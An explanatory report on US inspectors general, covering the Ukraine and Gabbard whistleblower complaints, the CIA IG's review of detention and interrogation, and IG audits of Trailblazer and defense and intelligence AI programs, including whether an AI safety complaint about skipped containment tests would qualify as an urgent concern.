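In August 2019, an intelligence employee complained to the IC IG, Michael Atkinson, about a phone call in which President Trump had asked Ukraine's president to investigate Joe Biden. Atkinson found that the complaint was an urgent concern and appeared credible. The acting DNI, Joseph Maguire, did not forward it to Congress within seven days.

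On September 3, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded that the law did not require the DNI to send the complaint to the committees. The definition of an "urgent concern" at the time covered problems in an "intelligence activity" within the DNI's responsibility. In *“Urgent Concern” Determination by the Inspector General of the Intelligence Community* (2019), the office reasoned that this excluded wrongdoing outside any intelligence activity or outside the intelligence community.

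The lawyers had a reasonable argument about the wording, because a president's call to a foreign leader isn't obviously an intelligence activity. The larger problem was that lawyers who served the president had overruled the IG on whether Congress should see a complaint about the president. Atkinson told the committees that the complaint existed, and they received it later in September, after the dispute became public. Trump removed Atkinson the following year.

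Congress made two relevant changes in 2022:

- **Who decides:** In March, it gave the IG "sole authority" within the executive branch to determine what is an urgent concern. The Congressional Research Service (2022) lists this among the steps Congress took to make whistleblower law clearer and more consistent.
- **What counts:** In December, it extended the definition to any federal intelligence activity that is a matter of national security. The complaint no longer has to concern the DNI's own programs or involve classified information.

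Under the change, a DNI could no longer cite a Justice Department opinion to overrule an IG in Atkinson's position, but could still miss the deadline, and the complainant couldn't sue. The change also doesn't help a complainant whose IG reads the definition narrowly.

### The 2025 complaint about the DNI

The complaint about Tulsi Gabbard, then the DNI, tested the direct route to the committees. An intelligence employee alleged that, for political reasons, officials had restricted a highly classified report and an intelligence agency's lawyers had failed to report a possible crime to the Justice Department. Gabbard denied wrongdoing.

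The sequence below comes mainly from Christopher Fox's letter to Congress of February 2, 2026, as quoted by the complainant's lawyers in Whistleblower Aid's *Response to February 7, 2026 Correspondence Received February 9, 2026* (2026) and described by Bertrand (2026), in *Whistleblower complaint centers on sharing of classified intelligence*:

- **May 21, 2025:** The IC IG's office receives the completed complaint.
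- **June 4:** The acting IC IG, Tamara Johnson, finds that the allegations would be an urgent concern if true, but can't determine whether they appear credible.
- **June 6:** The complainant learns of this and gives notice that they will contact the committees directly. Johnson's office asks the DNI's acting general counsel for security guidance the same day.
- **June 9:** After receiving new evidence, Johnson finds that the first allegation does not appear credible. She still can't assess the second.
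- **June to December:** The IC IG's office asks about the guidance at least once a month. Fox becomes IC IG in October and raises it with Gabbard in December.
- **January 30, 2026:** Gabbard gives final approval to share the complaint, according to CBS News' *Intelligence watchdog shares whistleblower complaint involving Gabbard with Congress after monthslong delay* (2026).
- **February 2:** Fox takes the complaint to the "Gang of Eight," the party leaders in both chambers and the senior members of the two intelligence committees. They may read it but not keep it.

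The general counsel of Gabbard's office told Fox that the delay arose because the complaint was complicated to classify, and Fox also cited a government shutdown and changes of leadership. Gabbard said she had known about the complaint in June but believed the matter was over, and that nobody told her until December 4 that she needed to issue guidance. Democrats argued that the law required her to send the complaint to Congress within 21 days. She replied that the deadline "only applies" to complaints that an IG finds both urgent and apparently credible, as Martina (2026) reported in *Gabbard rejects claims she withheld whistleblower complaint from Congress*.

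Gabbard was probably right that the 21-day deadline applies only to complaints the IG finds credible. The statute is loosely worded, but it gives people a separate way to reach the committees if the IG doesn't find their complaints credible. They would hardly need one if the DNI had to forward every complaint. In the IC IG's own chart of the procedure, only apparently credible complaints go to the DNI.

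That doesn't explain the eight-month wait for security guidance, which the complainant needed because Johnson had not found the complaint credible. The DNI's general counsel argued that the law set no deadline for providing the guidance. The complainant's lawyers, Andrew Bakaj and Mark Zaid, conceded that he might be "technically correct" but said no reasonable person would think the DNI could take as long as she liked. They accused her of deliberate obstruction.

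The two sides also disagreed about who had made the complaint hard to handle. The general counsel blamed the complainant for putting highly classified intelligence on the intake form. Whistleblower Aid said the original complaint was a single page with no compartmented information, and that the complainant added the classified evidence only when investigators asked for it.

Fox had little reason to exaggerate the delay, since he was a former Gabbard aide and wrote that he would probably not have called the complaint urgent himself. Yet he confirmed that his office had asked for guidance month after month. Those requests went to Gabbard's general counsel, so she may well not have known about them. Even on her account, one lawyer's failure to pass on a message could delay a warning to Congress for half a year.

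The dispute continued after the complaint arrived in February. Gabbard's office said it had met its obligations by informing the Gang of Eight, while the complainant's lawyers said their client had a right to submit it directly to the intelligence committees. When Bakaj offered to brief lawmakers, the general counsel warned that he or his client could face criminal charges if they revealed classified material, according to AP's *Gabbard’s office warns attorney against sharing classified complaint with Congress* (2026).

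*Warner, Himes Demand Answers from DNI on Delayed Whistleblower Complaint* (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, 2026) includes a letter saying that the complainant still had no guidance on February 24. Warner and Representative Jim Himes, the senior Democrats on the intelligence committees, also said the complaint was heavily redacted. The DNI's office had cited executive privilege, which normally protects a president's discussions with advisers, and refused to show the Gang of Eight the full intelligence report behind the complaint, so the lawmakers could read the allegation but not check it against the main evidence.

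### Would an AI safety concern qualify?

An urgent concern can be a serious problem, abuse, violation of law or deficiency in the "funding, administration, or operation of an intelligence activity." It can also be a false statement to Congress about such an activity, or a reprisal against someone who reported an urgent concern. A "difference of opinion concerning public policy" doesn't count. Nothing in the definition mentions AI or safety, so an IG would have to judge each case. Here is how some possible complaints from the engineer in the earlier example might fare:

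| The engineer's complaint | Would it be an urgent concern? |
|---|---|
| Managers skipped required containment tests on a model that analyzes intercepted messages | Probably |
| Managers told the intelligence committees that the tests had taken place | Yes, if the statement was false and the tests were material |
| The required tests are too weak to detect a dangerous model | Unclear; managers could call it a difference of opinion |
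| The government should not build AGI | No |
| Managers skipped the tests on a Defense Department model with no intelligence use | Probably not |

A national AGI project might not count as an "intelligence activity" even if the Director of National Intelligence ran it, because training a general-purpose model for science, industry and the military isn't clearly intelligence work. The Intelligence Community Inspector General could decide that it counts, and since 2022 no other executive-branch official has been able to overrule such a decision.

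The engineer would also need solid evidence. In one of the 2025–26 complaints, Fox found no urgent concern partly because the complainant speculated about officials' motives without supporting documents or witnesses. A test schedule with two missing entries would be much stronger evidence than a suspicion that managers cared more about speed than safety.

If the complaint didn't qualify, the engineer could bring it to the IG as an ordinary complaint about a danger to public safety. The IG could then send a seven-day letter, which covers any serious problem in the agency's programs, whether or not the problem involves an "intelligence activity." This may be the better route for many AI safety concerns, but the engineer would have no right to make the IG use it.

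### Protection for cleared staff

The U.S. Code forbids reprisals against intelligence employees who complain to the Inspector General of the Intelligence Community (IC IG), unless they knew the complaint was false or didn't care whether it was true. Separate provisions cover retaliatory personnel actions and the retaliatory removal of security clearances, which can end an engineer's career without a firing by cutting off access to classified projects. Government employees and contractors' staff can both ask the IC IG for an external review of a reprisal claim, but only after going through their own agency's process.

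A 2024 amendment also protects people who give an IG classified information they weren't cleared to see, provided they follow the security rules. A nondisclosure agreement can't override this protection. The engineer could therefore report test results from another compartment, but couldn't take the files home first.

The IG's duty to protect a complainant's identity doesn't apply if disclosure is unavoidable or prosecutors need the name. Even if the IG reveals nothing, managers in a compartment with 20 engineers might easily guess who complained about a particular test.

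There is little public evidence that these protections work well. In the six months to March 2026, the Intelligence Community Inspector General completed six reprisal investigations and partly substantiated one. In one of the others, a contractor's employee alleged that two officials had cut off their computer access and urged the company to end their contract, but the IG found the claim unsubstantiated. Some of these claims may have been weak, but the external reviews were also slow. The office closed three requests for external review in that period and still had 28 under evaluation.

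People at AI companies may also be ineligible to file an urgent concern. In one case, a defense contractor's employee alleged that the company had used Top Secret information in products it sold to foreign militaries. The IC IG could not treat the complaint as an urgent concern because the employer was neither part of the intelligence community nor one of its contractors. It referred the complaint to the DoD IG and two law-enforcement agencies. An engineer at an AI company that supplied only a non-intelligence part of the Defense Department would probably get the same result.

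Lawmakers have also proposed protections for AI workers. Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act, introduced in May 2025, would bar employers from punishing workers who report AI security vulnerabilities, violations of federal law or a failure to deal with serious dangers to the public. That September, California enacted a narrower law that protects certain safety staff at the largest AI developers when they report catastrophic risks. Both measures mainly address retaliation by employers. A state law can't authorize anyone to disclose federal secrets, so an engineer on a classified project would still need a route such as the IG to report what the test records contained.

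## What did the CIA inspector general achieve on detention and interrogation?

After the September 11 attacks, the CIA held suspected terrorists in secret prisons abroad and used force and threats to question some of them. The agency's leaders and the White House supported the program, and the Justice Department had approved its main methods. The CIA's inspector general (IG), John Helgerson, investigated it anyway. He documented abuses that an agency lawyer had missed, and his report helped cause a brief suspension of the harshest methods in 2004. But the program continued for years until other people ended it.

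### How the review began

In March 2002, the CIA captured its first important prisoner, Abu Zubaydah, a suspected al-Qaeda leader. On August 1, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel approved ten "enhanced interrogation techniques" for use on him. They included slaps, confinement in a small box, up to 11 days without sleep, and waterboarding, in which an interrogator pours water over a cloth on a bound prisoner's face to make him feel that he is drowning.

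Helgerson's office heard about the program in November 2002 from the CIA's head of operations. The Senate Intelligence Committee later found that the agency had already held at least 22 people by then, and that it had not briefed the inspector general until after a prisoner died. The prisoner had been chained partly naked to a concrete floor and probably died of cold.

In January 2003, the same official passed on allegations that CIA staff had used unauthorized methods on another prisoner, Abd al-Rahim al-Nashiri, and asked the IG to investigate. Some employees also feared that the agency was violating human rights at an overseas site. Helgerson opened a broader review that month and completed it on May 7, 2004. His report, *Counterterrorism Detention and Interrogation Activities* (CIA Office of Inspector General, 2004), is usually called the Special Review and covers September 2001 to mid-October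 2003.

### What the investigators could see

Helgerson's deputy led a team of 12, including investigators, inspectors, a lawyer and an auditor. According to the CIA Office of Inspector General, they collected more than 38,000 pages of documents and conducted over 100 interviews, including one with the CIA's director, George Tenet. They also visited the prisons.

The inspector general's best evidence was 92 videotapes of interrogations, 12 of which showed enhanced techniques. A CIA lawyer had watched the tapes in late 2002 and reported that the interrogators had followed the Justice Department's guidance.

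The CIA Office of Inspector General watched the same tapes in May 2003 and compared them with the written logs and cables. The Justice Department had approved applying a small amount of water to a cloth in a controlled way, but the tapes showed interrogators continuously pouring large volumes of water. One interrogator admitted the difference and explained that the CIA's version was "for real."

The lawyer worked for the office that had sought the legal approval, so he was in effect checking his colleagues' work. The IG's staff did not have this conflict of interest, which is the kind Congress had in mind when it created IGs.

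The investigators also found that 11 of the tapes were blank, two were almost blank and two were broken. The tapes did not cover one 21-hour period that included two waterboarding sessions. CIA officials destroyed the tapes in 2005, so the IG's notes are among the few independent records of what was on them.

### Unauthorized methods

Helgerson's staff heard about many methods that neither the Justice Department nor CIA headquarters had approved:

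- **A gun and a drill:** Around New Year 2003, an officer with no interrogation training cocked an unloaded handgun near al-Nashiri's head. He also revved a power drill while al-Nashiri stood naked and hooded.
- **Threats to families:** An interrogator told Abu Zubaydah that he would cut his mother's throat if an American child died because of something he had concealed. Interrogators reportedly also threatened to kill the children of Khalid Sheikh Mohammed, who planned the September 11 attacks.
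- **Fake executions:** Officers fired a gun outside an interrogation room and then led the prisoner past a guard who was pretending to be a dead detainee.
- **Pressure on the neck:** In July 2002, an officer reportedly pressed on a prisoner's carotid artery until he began to faint, shook him awake and did it twice more.

The staff could not resolve some of the allegations because witnesses disagreed or the accounts were too vague. But several officers admitted to mock executions or confirmed that they had heard about them.

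Helgerson attributed many of the abuses to poor guidance and supervision. Tenet did not issue formal rules for interrogations and prison conditions until January 2003. By then, the CIA had detained 40 of the 119 people it is known to have held, according to the Senate Intelligence Committee. Helgerson found that the rules were an improvement but still left "substantial room for misinterpretation." He also credited staff at some sites with generally following procedures and documenting what they did.

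### How often the CIA used the waterboard

The CIA waterboarded three people. Helgerson's staff counted each time an interrogator poured water and found at least 83 for Abu Zubaydah in August 2002, two for al-Nashiri that November and 183 for Mohammed in March 2003.

These numbers mattered because the Justice Department had based its approval on what the CIA told it. The CIA had said that it might repeat some techniques but that repetition would "not be substantial," because the techniques would soon lose their effect. In July 2003, Tenet and the CIA's general counsel told senior officials about the expanded use of the technique, and Attorney General John Ashcroft said it was still within the legal advice. At the time, the CIA told him it had applied the technique 119 times to one person. If that person was Mohammed, as seems likely, the figure was 64 too low.

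Interrogators waterboarded Mohammed two months after Helgerson opened his review, so the review did not deter the most intensive use of the program's harshest technique. It later provided a detailed account of what had gone wrong.

### Legal advice and effectiveness

Without declaring the program illegal, Helgerson pointed out that the August 2002 opinion covered the criminal ban on torture but did not address a separate treaty commitment to prevent "cruel, inhuman or degrading" treatment. The CIA had also never obtained a signed update that reflected how interrogators were actually using the techniques.

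The agency's medical office was more critical of the science behind the approval. The CIA had relied on the experience of American troops whom the military had waterboarded in training. The doctors argued that the CIA's use of waterboarding was so different that the training experience was "almost irrelevant."

Some officers feared that they might be prosecuted and that the government would not stand behind them. One said that in ten years they would be "sorry we're doing this," although he thought it had to be done. These fears probably helped Helgerson, because officers worried about their own legal position had a reason to put their concerns on record.

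The CIA Office of Inspector General assessed the effectiveness of detention separately from that of particular interrogation techniques. It concluded that there was "no doubt" that the program as a whole had been effective, because it had helped the CIA identify terrorists and had produced over 3,000 intelligence reports by the end of April 2003. But the office found no evidence that the plots the prisoners described were imminent, and it could not tell whether the enhanced techniques had produced information that the CIA would not otherwise have obtained.

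Part of the problem was that analysts often didn't know what a prisoner knew. If he didn't answer a question, headquarters tended to assume he was hiding something and recommended more force. Before Abu Zubaydah's last waterboarding session, his interrogators believed he was already cooperating, but senior officials ordered them to continue. Officials from headquarters watched the session and reported he no longer needed such treatment.

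Even Helgerson's cautious verdict may have been too favorable. The Senate Intelligence Committee concluded in 2014 that CIA staff had given his office inaccurate information about the program's operation and effectiveness, and that this information was included in his review and never corrected. The CIA denied that it had systematically misled its overseers, but its director at the time, John Brennan, said it was "unknowable" whether the techniques had led prisoners to give useful information. Helgerson had reached a similar conclusion ten years earlier.

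The CIA never commissioned a study that might have answered the question. The Los Angeles Times article *CIA reportedly declined to closely evaluate harsh interrogations* describes smaller reviews that followed, including a highly favorable one of about ten pages by a former official who was not an interrogation expert.

Helgerson also recommended ways to manage the program better, but the government blacked out the recommendations when it released the review in 2009. Outsiders therefore could not compare them with what the CIA did next.

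### What happened inside the government

CIA managers expected the findings. The agency's medical office commented on a draft in January 2004 (CIA, 2004). On May 3, four days before Helgerson finished, a senior operations manager ordered an informal assessment of the program (Crumpton, *Operational Review of CIA Detainee Program*, 2004). The draft may have prompted this order, but so may the photographs of American soldiers abusing Iraqi prisoners at Abu Ghraib, published a few days earlier.

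Helgerson also sent his findings outside the agency. The CIA Office of Inspector General's *Letter re Final Report of Special Review* (2004) shows that on May 17 he sent the review to Brent Scowcroft, who chaired a White House board that monitors the legality of intelligence work.

The review had its clearest effect at the Justice Department. Jack Goldsmith, who had headed the Office of Legal Counsel since 2003, learned from it that the CIA might not have kept to the assumptions in the 2002 opinion. In late May, he advised the agency not to use the waterboard until his lawyers had reexamined it. Tenet suspended all the enhanced techniques in early June.

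The CIA resumed some of the suspended techniques that summer with the administration's approval, though it never waterboarded anyone again. The Office of Legal Counsel approved enhanced techniques in new opinions in 2005 and 2007. Those opinions relied on CIA information that the Senate Intelligence Committee found inaccurate.

The Justice Department was also concerned about how the review portrayed Ashcroft. Goldsmith (2004), in *Letter from Jack Goldsmith, OLC, to George Tenet, CIA*, asked Tenet on June 18 to return the report to Helgerson to edit "ambiguous statements" about Ashcroft's remarks at the July 2003 meeting. In the version later made public, still dated May 7, Ashcroft affirms that the CIA's conduct was within the legal advice.

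The IG's office had more success investigating a death outside the main program. In June 2003, a CIA contractor in Afghanistan allegedly beat a prisoner with a large metal flashlight, and the man died in custody. Helgerson's staff investigated with the Justice Department. A year later, prosecutors charged the contractor with four counts of assault. The CIA Office of Inspector General described this as the first prosecution of a civilian for abuses in the wars in Afghanistan and Iraq. A jury convicted him in 2006. In the case of the gun and the drill, the Justice Department declined to prosecute in September 2003 and left any discipline to the CIA.

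In 2005, Tenet's successor, Porter Goss, asked Helgerson in writing not to start new reviews of the program until he had finished the existing ones. The request apparently did not count as a formal use of Goss's power to prohibit reviews, since the CIA IG's office was among the six that reported no such use to GAO in 2009.

### What Congress and the public learned

An IG's reports to Congress are less useful when few members may read them. The CIA briefed the leaders of the intelligence committees on the enhanced techniques starting in the fall of 2002, and the agency's general counsel recalled that none of the leaders objected. According to the Senate Intelligence Committee, the agency gave its first Senate briefing only after interrogators had used the techniques. The CIA then refused to tell the committee's other members about the program until September 6, 2006, the day President Bush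 publicly acknowledged it. By then, 117 of the 119 known prisoners had entered CIA custody.

The public learned about the Special Review in stages:

1. **Press reports:** By 2007, newspapers had reported Helgerson's warning that some approved methods appeared to be cruel, inhuman and degrading. Perrspectives, a political blog, quotes one of these reports.
2. **A first release:** The government published a version that withheld most of the pages, including the first 14.
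3. **A fuller version:** On August 24, 2009, the Justice Department released a much more complete text, which The Independent's *Full text* made available to readers. It was responding to a records request that the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) had made in 2004.
4. **More details in 2016:** After an ACLU lawsuit, the CIA released passages on psychologists who worked as interrogators and on the use of cold water, according to CIA Office of Inspector General's *CIA OIG Special Review* (2004).

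Most of Helgerson's findings therefore took more than five years, and the persistence of an outside group, to become public. He had no power to declassify his own report.

### Hayden's inquiry into the IG's office

Helgerson continued to investigate detention cases, and some CIA officers thought he was treating them unfairly. In 2007, the agency's new director, Michael Hayden, ordered an inquiry into the IG's office. The lawyer he chose to lead it, Robert Deitz, was a longtime associate who worked for him as a senior adviser.

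Hayden had some reasonable grounds for concern. The Los Angeles Times (2007) reported that senior operations officers had complained to him about the IG's criticism of them. Some investigations had also lasted for years while the employees involved waited to learn whether they would lose their careers. A CIA spokesman said Hayden had accepted the vast majority of the office's findings and wanted to "help the office do even better." Another spokesman called the inquiry a "straightforward management review," according to the Los Angeles Times.

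Critics objected to Hayden, as CIA director, investigating the agency's own inspector general. In the Los Angeles Times article *Lawmakers criticize CIA inquiry*, Representative Silvestre Reyes, who chaired the House Intelligence Committee, called the inquiry "troubling" and said Congress would defend the IG's independence. The Senate Intelligence Committee later concluded that Hayden had ordered the inquiry in response to Helgerson's work on detention.

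The inquiry led to several changes. The Los Angeles Times article *CIA places controls on its inspector general* reports that the office would install equipment to record its interviews and that Helgerson had promised faster investigations. A new website would help employees find lawyers and let them examine draft reports. The Las Vegas Sun adds that a "quality control officer" would oversee the office's methods. It criticized this post and a new ombudsman as threats to the office's independence.

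Some of these changes were sensible. A recording protects the witness as well as the investigator, and an employee facing serious accusations should be able to point out mistakes before a report is final. But early access to drafts could help people coordinate their stories. Hayden's process was harder to defend than the results, because he could have asked another agency's IG to look into the complaints instead of using his own adviser.

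It is also unclear how freely Helgerson agreed. The Project On Government Oversight (POGO) first thought that Hayden had imposed the changes, and called the inquiry perhaps the "most astonishing known infringement" of an IG's independence. POGO later clarified that account in *Updating the Record*.

Helgerson's earlier work also limited what he could do later. In January 2008, he withdrew from a new inquiry with the Justice Department because he had helped prepare the 2004 review and had discussed its findings with officials (Helgerson 2008). The government blacked out the inquiry's subject, but it was probably the destruction of the tapes, which had become public the month before.

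### The search of the Senate committee's computers

In March 2009, the Senate Intelligence Committee voted 14 to 1 to study the CIA program. On August 24, the day a fuller version of the Special Review came out, Attorney General Eric Holder reopened a criminal inquiry into some interrogations. Chambliss, Burr and colleagues write in *Minority Views of Vice Chairman Chambliss* that the committee's Republicans then withdrew from the study because they expected important witnesses to refuse interviews. Holder's inquiry closed in 2012 without charges.

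The committee's staff read CIA documents at an agency facility, on a computer network that the CIA had set up in June 2009. The network had a separate drive for the staff's own work. CIA officials came to suspect that the staff had obtained internal documents the agency had not meant to give them, and some CIA employees looked at the staff's drive to find out.

The CIA's IG was now David Buckley. He opened an investigation on January 30, 2014, and finished it on July 18. A one-page public account, CIA Office of Inspector General's *Summary of Report* (2014), gives his main findings:

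- **Improper access:** Two CIA lawyers and three computer specialists had improperly accessed the committee staff's drive or caused others to do so.
- **A search of emails:** Brennan ordered a halt, but the CIA's security office did not know about his order. It searched the staff's emails for keywords and read some of them.
- **An unsupported accusation:** The CIA had reported the Senate staff to the Justice Department for a possible crime, but the official who wrote the letter had relied on inaccurate information.
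- **A lack of candor:** The three computer specialists had not been open with Buckley's investigators.

The Justice Department declined to open a criminal investigation of either the CIA employees or the Senate staff. Buckley did not examine the Senate staff's conduct, so he did not settle the CIA's original complaint against them.

Brennan had strongly rejected the committee's accusations, but PBS reported that he backed down after Buckley's findings. He apologized to the committee's chairwoman, Senator Dianne Feinstein, and set up an accountability board under a former senator, Evan Bayh, according to the Los Angeles Times' *CIA apologizes, admits it improperly searched Senate computers* (2014). The IG achieved something the committee could not do on its own, because Brennan could hardly dismiss a finding from his own agency's IG as politics, as he easily could a senator's accusation.

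The accountability board largely undid the inspector general's result. It accepted that the five employees had looked at the drive but recommended no discipline, reasoning that the CIA and the committee had never clearly agreed who could access it and that the employees had acted reasonably in an unusual situation. The CIA released the board's report, *Final Report of the Rendition, Detention, and Interrogation Network Agency Accountability Board* (2014), in January 2015.

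The board had a fair point about the lack of clear rules. But Brennan had chosen its members, and three of the five were CIA officers, so the agency was again judging its own employees. In January 2015, the CIA also released a redacted version of Buckley's full report, *Agency Access to the SSCI Shared Drive on RDINet* (CIA Office of Inspector General, 2014), so outsiders could still compare the two accounts.

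The Intercept (2015) reported that Buckley left that same January for what a CIA spokesman called an opportunity in the private sector. There is no public evidence that the CIA forced him out.

The committee published a 500-page summary of its study on December 9, 2014. The full report runs to 6,700 pages and remains classified (Feinstein's 2014 statement to the Senate, *Senate Select Committee on Intelligence Study of the CIA's Detention and Interrogation*). In 2016, the CIA IG's office disclosed that its staff had mistakenly deleted its electronic copy of the full report and destroyed the disk it came on. The CIA had another copy, but the mistake was embarrassing for an office whose own review had documented blank tapes and missing records.

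### What the IG changed and what others changed

| Change | The IG's part | Other people's part |
|---|---|---|
| Written rules for interrogations, January 2003 | Small; the review had only just begun | Tenet issued them after a death and reports of abuse |
| Suspension of enhanced techniques, June 2004 | Large; Goldsmith relied on the review | Abu Ghraib and leaked legal opinions added pressure |
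| Conviction of the contractor, 2006 | Large; the office helped investigate | Prosecutors brought the case |
| Ban on cruel, inhuman and degrading treatment, December 2005 | Indirect at most | Congress passed it after press reports of abuse |
| Public acknowledgment of the program, September 2006 | Indirect at most | The press had exposed the prisons, and the Supreme Court had ruled that the Geneva Conventions protected al-Qaeda prisoners |
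| End of the program, January 2009 | Indirect | President Obama issued an executive order |
| Legal limit on interrogation methods, 2015 | Indirect; the Senate study drew on the review | Congress passed it after the Senate study |

Helgerson had the most influence on people who already had access to the program and could use his evidence, such as Goldsmith. He had much less influence on the decision to have such a program, which the White House supported until 2009. Journalists, courts and Congress changed that decision, although they often had less complete information than he did in 2004.

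### Why the 2004 review was possible

Helgerson had advantages that another IG might lack. A senior manager told him about the program and asked him to investigate part of it, and Tenet, who had the power to stop the review, let it proceed. Helgerson had also worked at the CIA for decades, so colleagues were probably more willing to trust him with its secrets. That trust had limits, and in 2006 the CIA fired Mary McCarthy, who had worked on detention cases in his office, after accusing her of leaking classified information. She denied the accusation.

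The evidence was also unusually good. Interrogators had filmed Abu Zubaydah, partly to have a record of his medical care in case he died of his wounds, and they sent detailed cables to headquarters. The IG's staff could check what people told them against these records, even though interrogators had made them for other reasons. At the prison where the man died of cold, the CIA kept few formal records, so investigators had to rely much more on what officers chose to admit.

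## What have inspectors general found in secret technology and AI programs?

John Helgerson's staff at the CIA could compare a videotape of an interrogation with a legal memo. Checking a secret AI project would be harder, because an auditor might have to judge whether a containment test was good enough to detect a dangerous model. Inspectors general have occasionally examined technical choices of this kind with help from specialists, but their published work on AI deals mostly with policies, contracts and security controls.

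### The Trailblazer audit

Around 2000, the NSA needed better ways to find useful intelligence in the growing volume of digital communications. Its staff had developed a fairly small system called ThinThread, but the agency's leaders preferred Trailblazer, a much larger program that was meant to rely mainly on commercial technology and start working in 2009.

Three former NSA employees and a former congressional staff member complained to the Defense Department's hotline in 2002. According to the Department of Defense Office of Inspector General's *Requirements for the TRAILBLAZER and THINTHREAD Systems* (2004), they alleged that Trailblazer had wasted a large sum of money (the figure is redacted in the public version). They also alleged that the NSA had disregarded solutions to urgent national security needs and changed or suppressed studies.

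The auditors worked on the case from April 2003 to May 2004. They interviewed NSA employees and contractors, many of whom asked to remain anonymous because they feared reprisals from management. Technical specialists from the IG's office helped with the analysis.

The auditors also used earlier studies by people who knew the technology. In a July 2001 study ordered by the House Intelligence Committee, outside experts criticized Trailblazer as poorly executed. In March 2002, a team that tested ThinThread reported no technical issues that would prevent it from performing a function whose description is redacted.

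The NSA's own IG had also examined Trailblazer, but focused on a contract and reported excessive labor rates and cost increases that lacked a proper basis. The DoD IG went further by asking whether the NSA had ignored a better technical option.

The NSA's director strongly disagreed with the DoD inspector general's findings. He replied that the world's most advanced experts in the field had assessed the situation and were confident in what the agency was doing. The NSA rejected two of the six recommendations and partly accepted the other four. But it began setting up an independent team to review Trailblazer before officials decided whether to move the program into full development, and the inspector general's office praised that step.

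The managers of an AI project could make the same argument as the director, and they might be right that their researchers understand the model better than any auditor. But an IG can find out whether other qualified people raised objections, and how managers responded, without knowing more than the researchers. The Trailblazer auditors could do this because several groups of experts had already studied the two systems. In a small compartment where nobody had written a critical assessment, an IG might have to commission one.

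The DoD IG completed the report in December 2004. The public version is so heavily redacted that readers can't tell what the auditors concluded about most of the allegations. The NSA abandoned Trailblazer in 2006 after delays and large cost overruns. That outcome suggests the complainants' doubts were reasonable, but it doesn't prove that ThinThread would have worked.

In 2007, FBI agents investigating leaks searched the homes of the four complainants behind the audit, though prosecutors never charged them. The FBI also searched the home of Thomas Drake, a senior NSA official who had given the auditors information. Prosecutors charged him in 2010 with illegally keeping classified documents, among other offenses. They dropped those charges the following year, and he pleaded guilty to a misdemeanor for exceeding his authorized use of a government computer. The government did not charge Drake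 for talking to auditors, but his case is unlikely to reassure an engineer who is thinking of reporting skipped safety tests.

### The Defense Department's AI programs

The Department of Defense Office of Inspector General published an early review of the department's AI work on June 29, 2020. Its *Audit of Governance and Protection of Department of Defense Artificial Intelligence Data* covered the department's progress in writing rules for AI and how well the department protected AI data and technology.

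The Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, which helped the rest of the Defense Department adopt AI, missed a March 2020 deadline for publishing its governance framework. The auditors also wanted it to settle on a standard definition of AI and find a way to track AI projects accurately, according to C4ISRNET's *Watchdog finds the Pentagon needs to improve artificial intelligence project management* (2020). The center still planned to publish the framework, but the public report blacks out the new date.

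Four parts of the Department of Defense and two contractors had failed to apply security controls consistently, according to ExecutiveGov's article *DoD IG*. The department's Office of Inspector General told the military services to monitor their networks for unusual activity and to secure data centers, server racks and the keys to them. These ordinary computer-security measures would matter a great deal in a national AGI project, because a thief who copied the model's weights could take most of what the project had built.

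The next review concerned Project Maven, which developed the military's Maven targeting software. The Department of Defense Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of Contract Monitoring and Management for Project Maven* (2022) examined whether the Army and the Maven team had monitored the project's contracts properly. It covered four contracts and one cooperative agreement and found that officials had followed the rules, according to MeriTalk, a government technology news site.

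The inspector general criticized the Maven team for not writing down how it monitored the contractors' work. Maven was due to move to another part of the department, and its new managers would need to know how to supervise the contractors. The IG recommended that the team formalize its procedures and that the department's acquisition officials consider whether other programs should use any of them, according to C4ISRNET's *Inspector general criticizes documentation on Pentagon's artificial intelligence project* (2022).

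The recommendations were sensible, but an official could supervise a contract perfectly and still receive software that misidentified targets. The evaluators set out to check compliance with purchasing rules, so a good result is only weak evidence that the software was reliable.

In November 2024, the Department of Defense Office of Inspector General (DoD IG) released a broader evaluation of the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, the center's successor, which is now the Super Intelligence Office. The evaluators examined its AI strategy, its policies and how it acquired AI products. The DoD IG said the AI office was overdue on some of its required work and described the evaluation as one of a series on AI. The evaluation does not cover the contracts, worth up to $200 million each, that the AI office awarded to four leading AI companies in 2025.

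### The audits Congress ordered

Congress ordered a much wider set of reviews in December 2022. Under *FY2023 NDAA, Section 6721* (U.S. Congress, 2022), part of that year's defense authorization law, every IG who oversees an intelligence agency or office had to audit its AI work within two years and brief Congress on the results. The IGs had to examine:

- the agency's efforts to develop, buy and use AI to improve intelligence "in a timely manner," and whether those efforts followed the intelligence community's AI policies and principles;
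- how far the agency had carried out the law's other requirements on emerging technology;
- any administrative or technical barriers to the "accelerated adoption" of AI.

Congress was worried that intelligence agencies were adopting AI too slowly. The law's reference to policies and principles allowed an inspector general to ask about safety, but an inspector general could meet the law's requirements without testing any models.

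The Justice Department inspector general's *Audit of the DEA's and FBI's Efforts to Integrate Artificial Intelligence* (2024) is one of the more detailed audits. Auditors interviewed officials and reviewed policies at the FBI and the DEA's small intelligence office, and found that both were at an early stage of integrating AI. The DEA office used one AI tool, which another intelligence agency had supplied to summarize foreign reports about drugs. The auditors thought the office should look for more ways to use AI, because its staff still reviewed thousands of investigative reports a month by hand.

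The FBI had more extensive controls. It was compiling its first full inventory of AI uses, and since 2021 new uses had needed approval from an ethics council. The council approved 20 uses between January 2022 and July 2024, after an average wait of 40 days. Another 17 were still pending in July 2024, after an average of 173 days. The FBI had paused most of these reviews while it adjusted to new government rules on AI.

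The auditors rightly listed this backlog among the barriers to adopting AI, but a delay can also mean that officials are taking a review seriously. The auditors did not examine the council's work comprehensively, so their figures don't show whether it made good decisions. They also learned that the council's reviews had originally excluded AI on national security systems. The FBI later decided to include it, in anticipation of a White House memorandum.

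FBI officials also told the auditors that commercial software may contain AI features the seller hasn't disclosed. The FBI often can't detect them without a detailed list of the software's components, which few sellers provide. An agency could therefore give an IG an honest but incomplete inventory of its AI.

One of the IG's five recommendations was that both agencies send Congress reports that had been due in June 2023. The DEA fixed one problem during the audit by giving a contracting officer the authority to make certain research agreements.

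The Energy Department's IG reached similar conclusions in *Progress Is Needed to Support the Department of Energy's Integration* (2024), finding that the department's intelligence office had met only one of 13 requirements. Eleven of the others depended on the DNI, who had not yet acted on most of them. Managers accepted all three of the IG's recommendations, which concerned an overdue report to Congress, funding and staff training.

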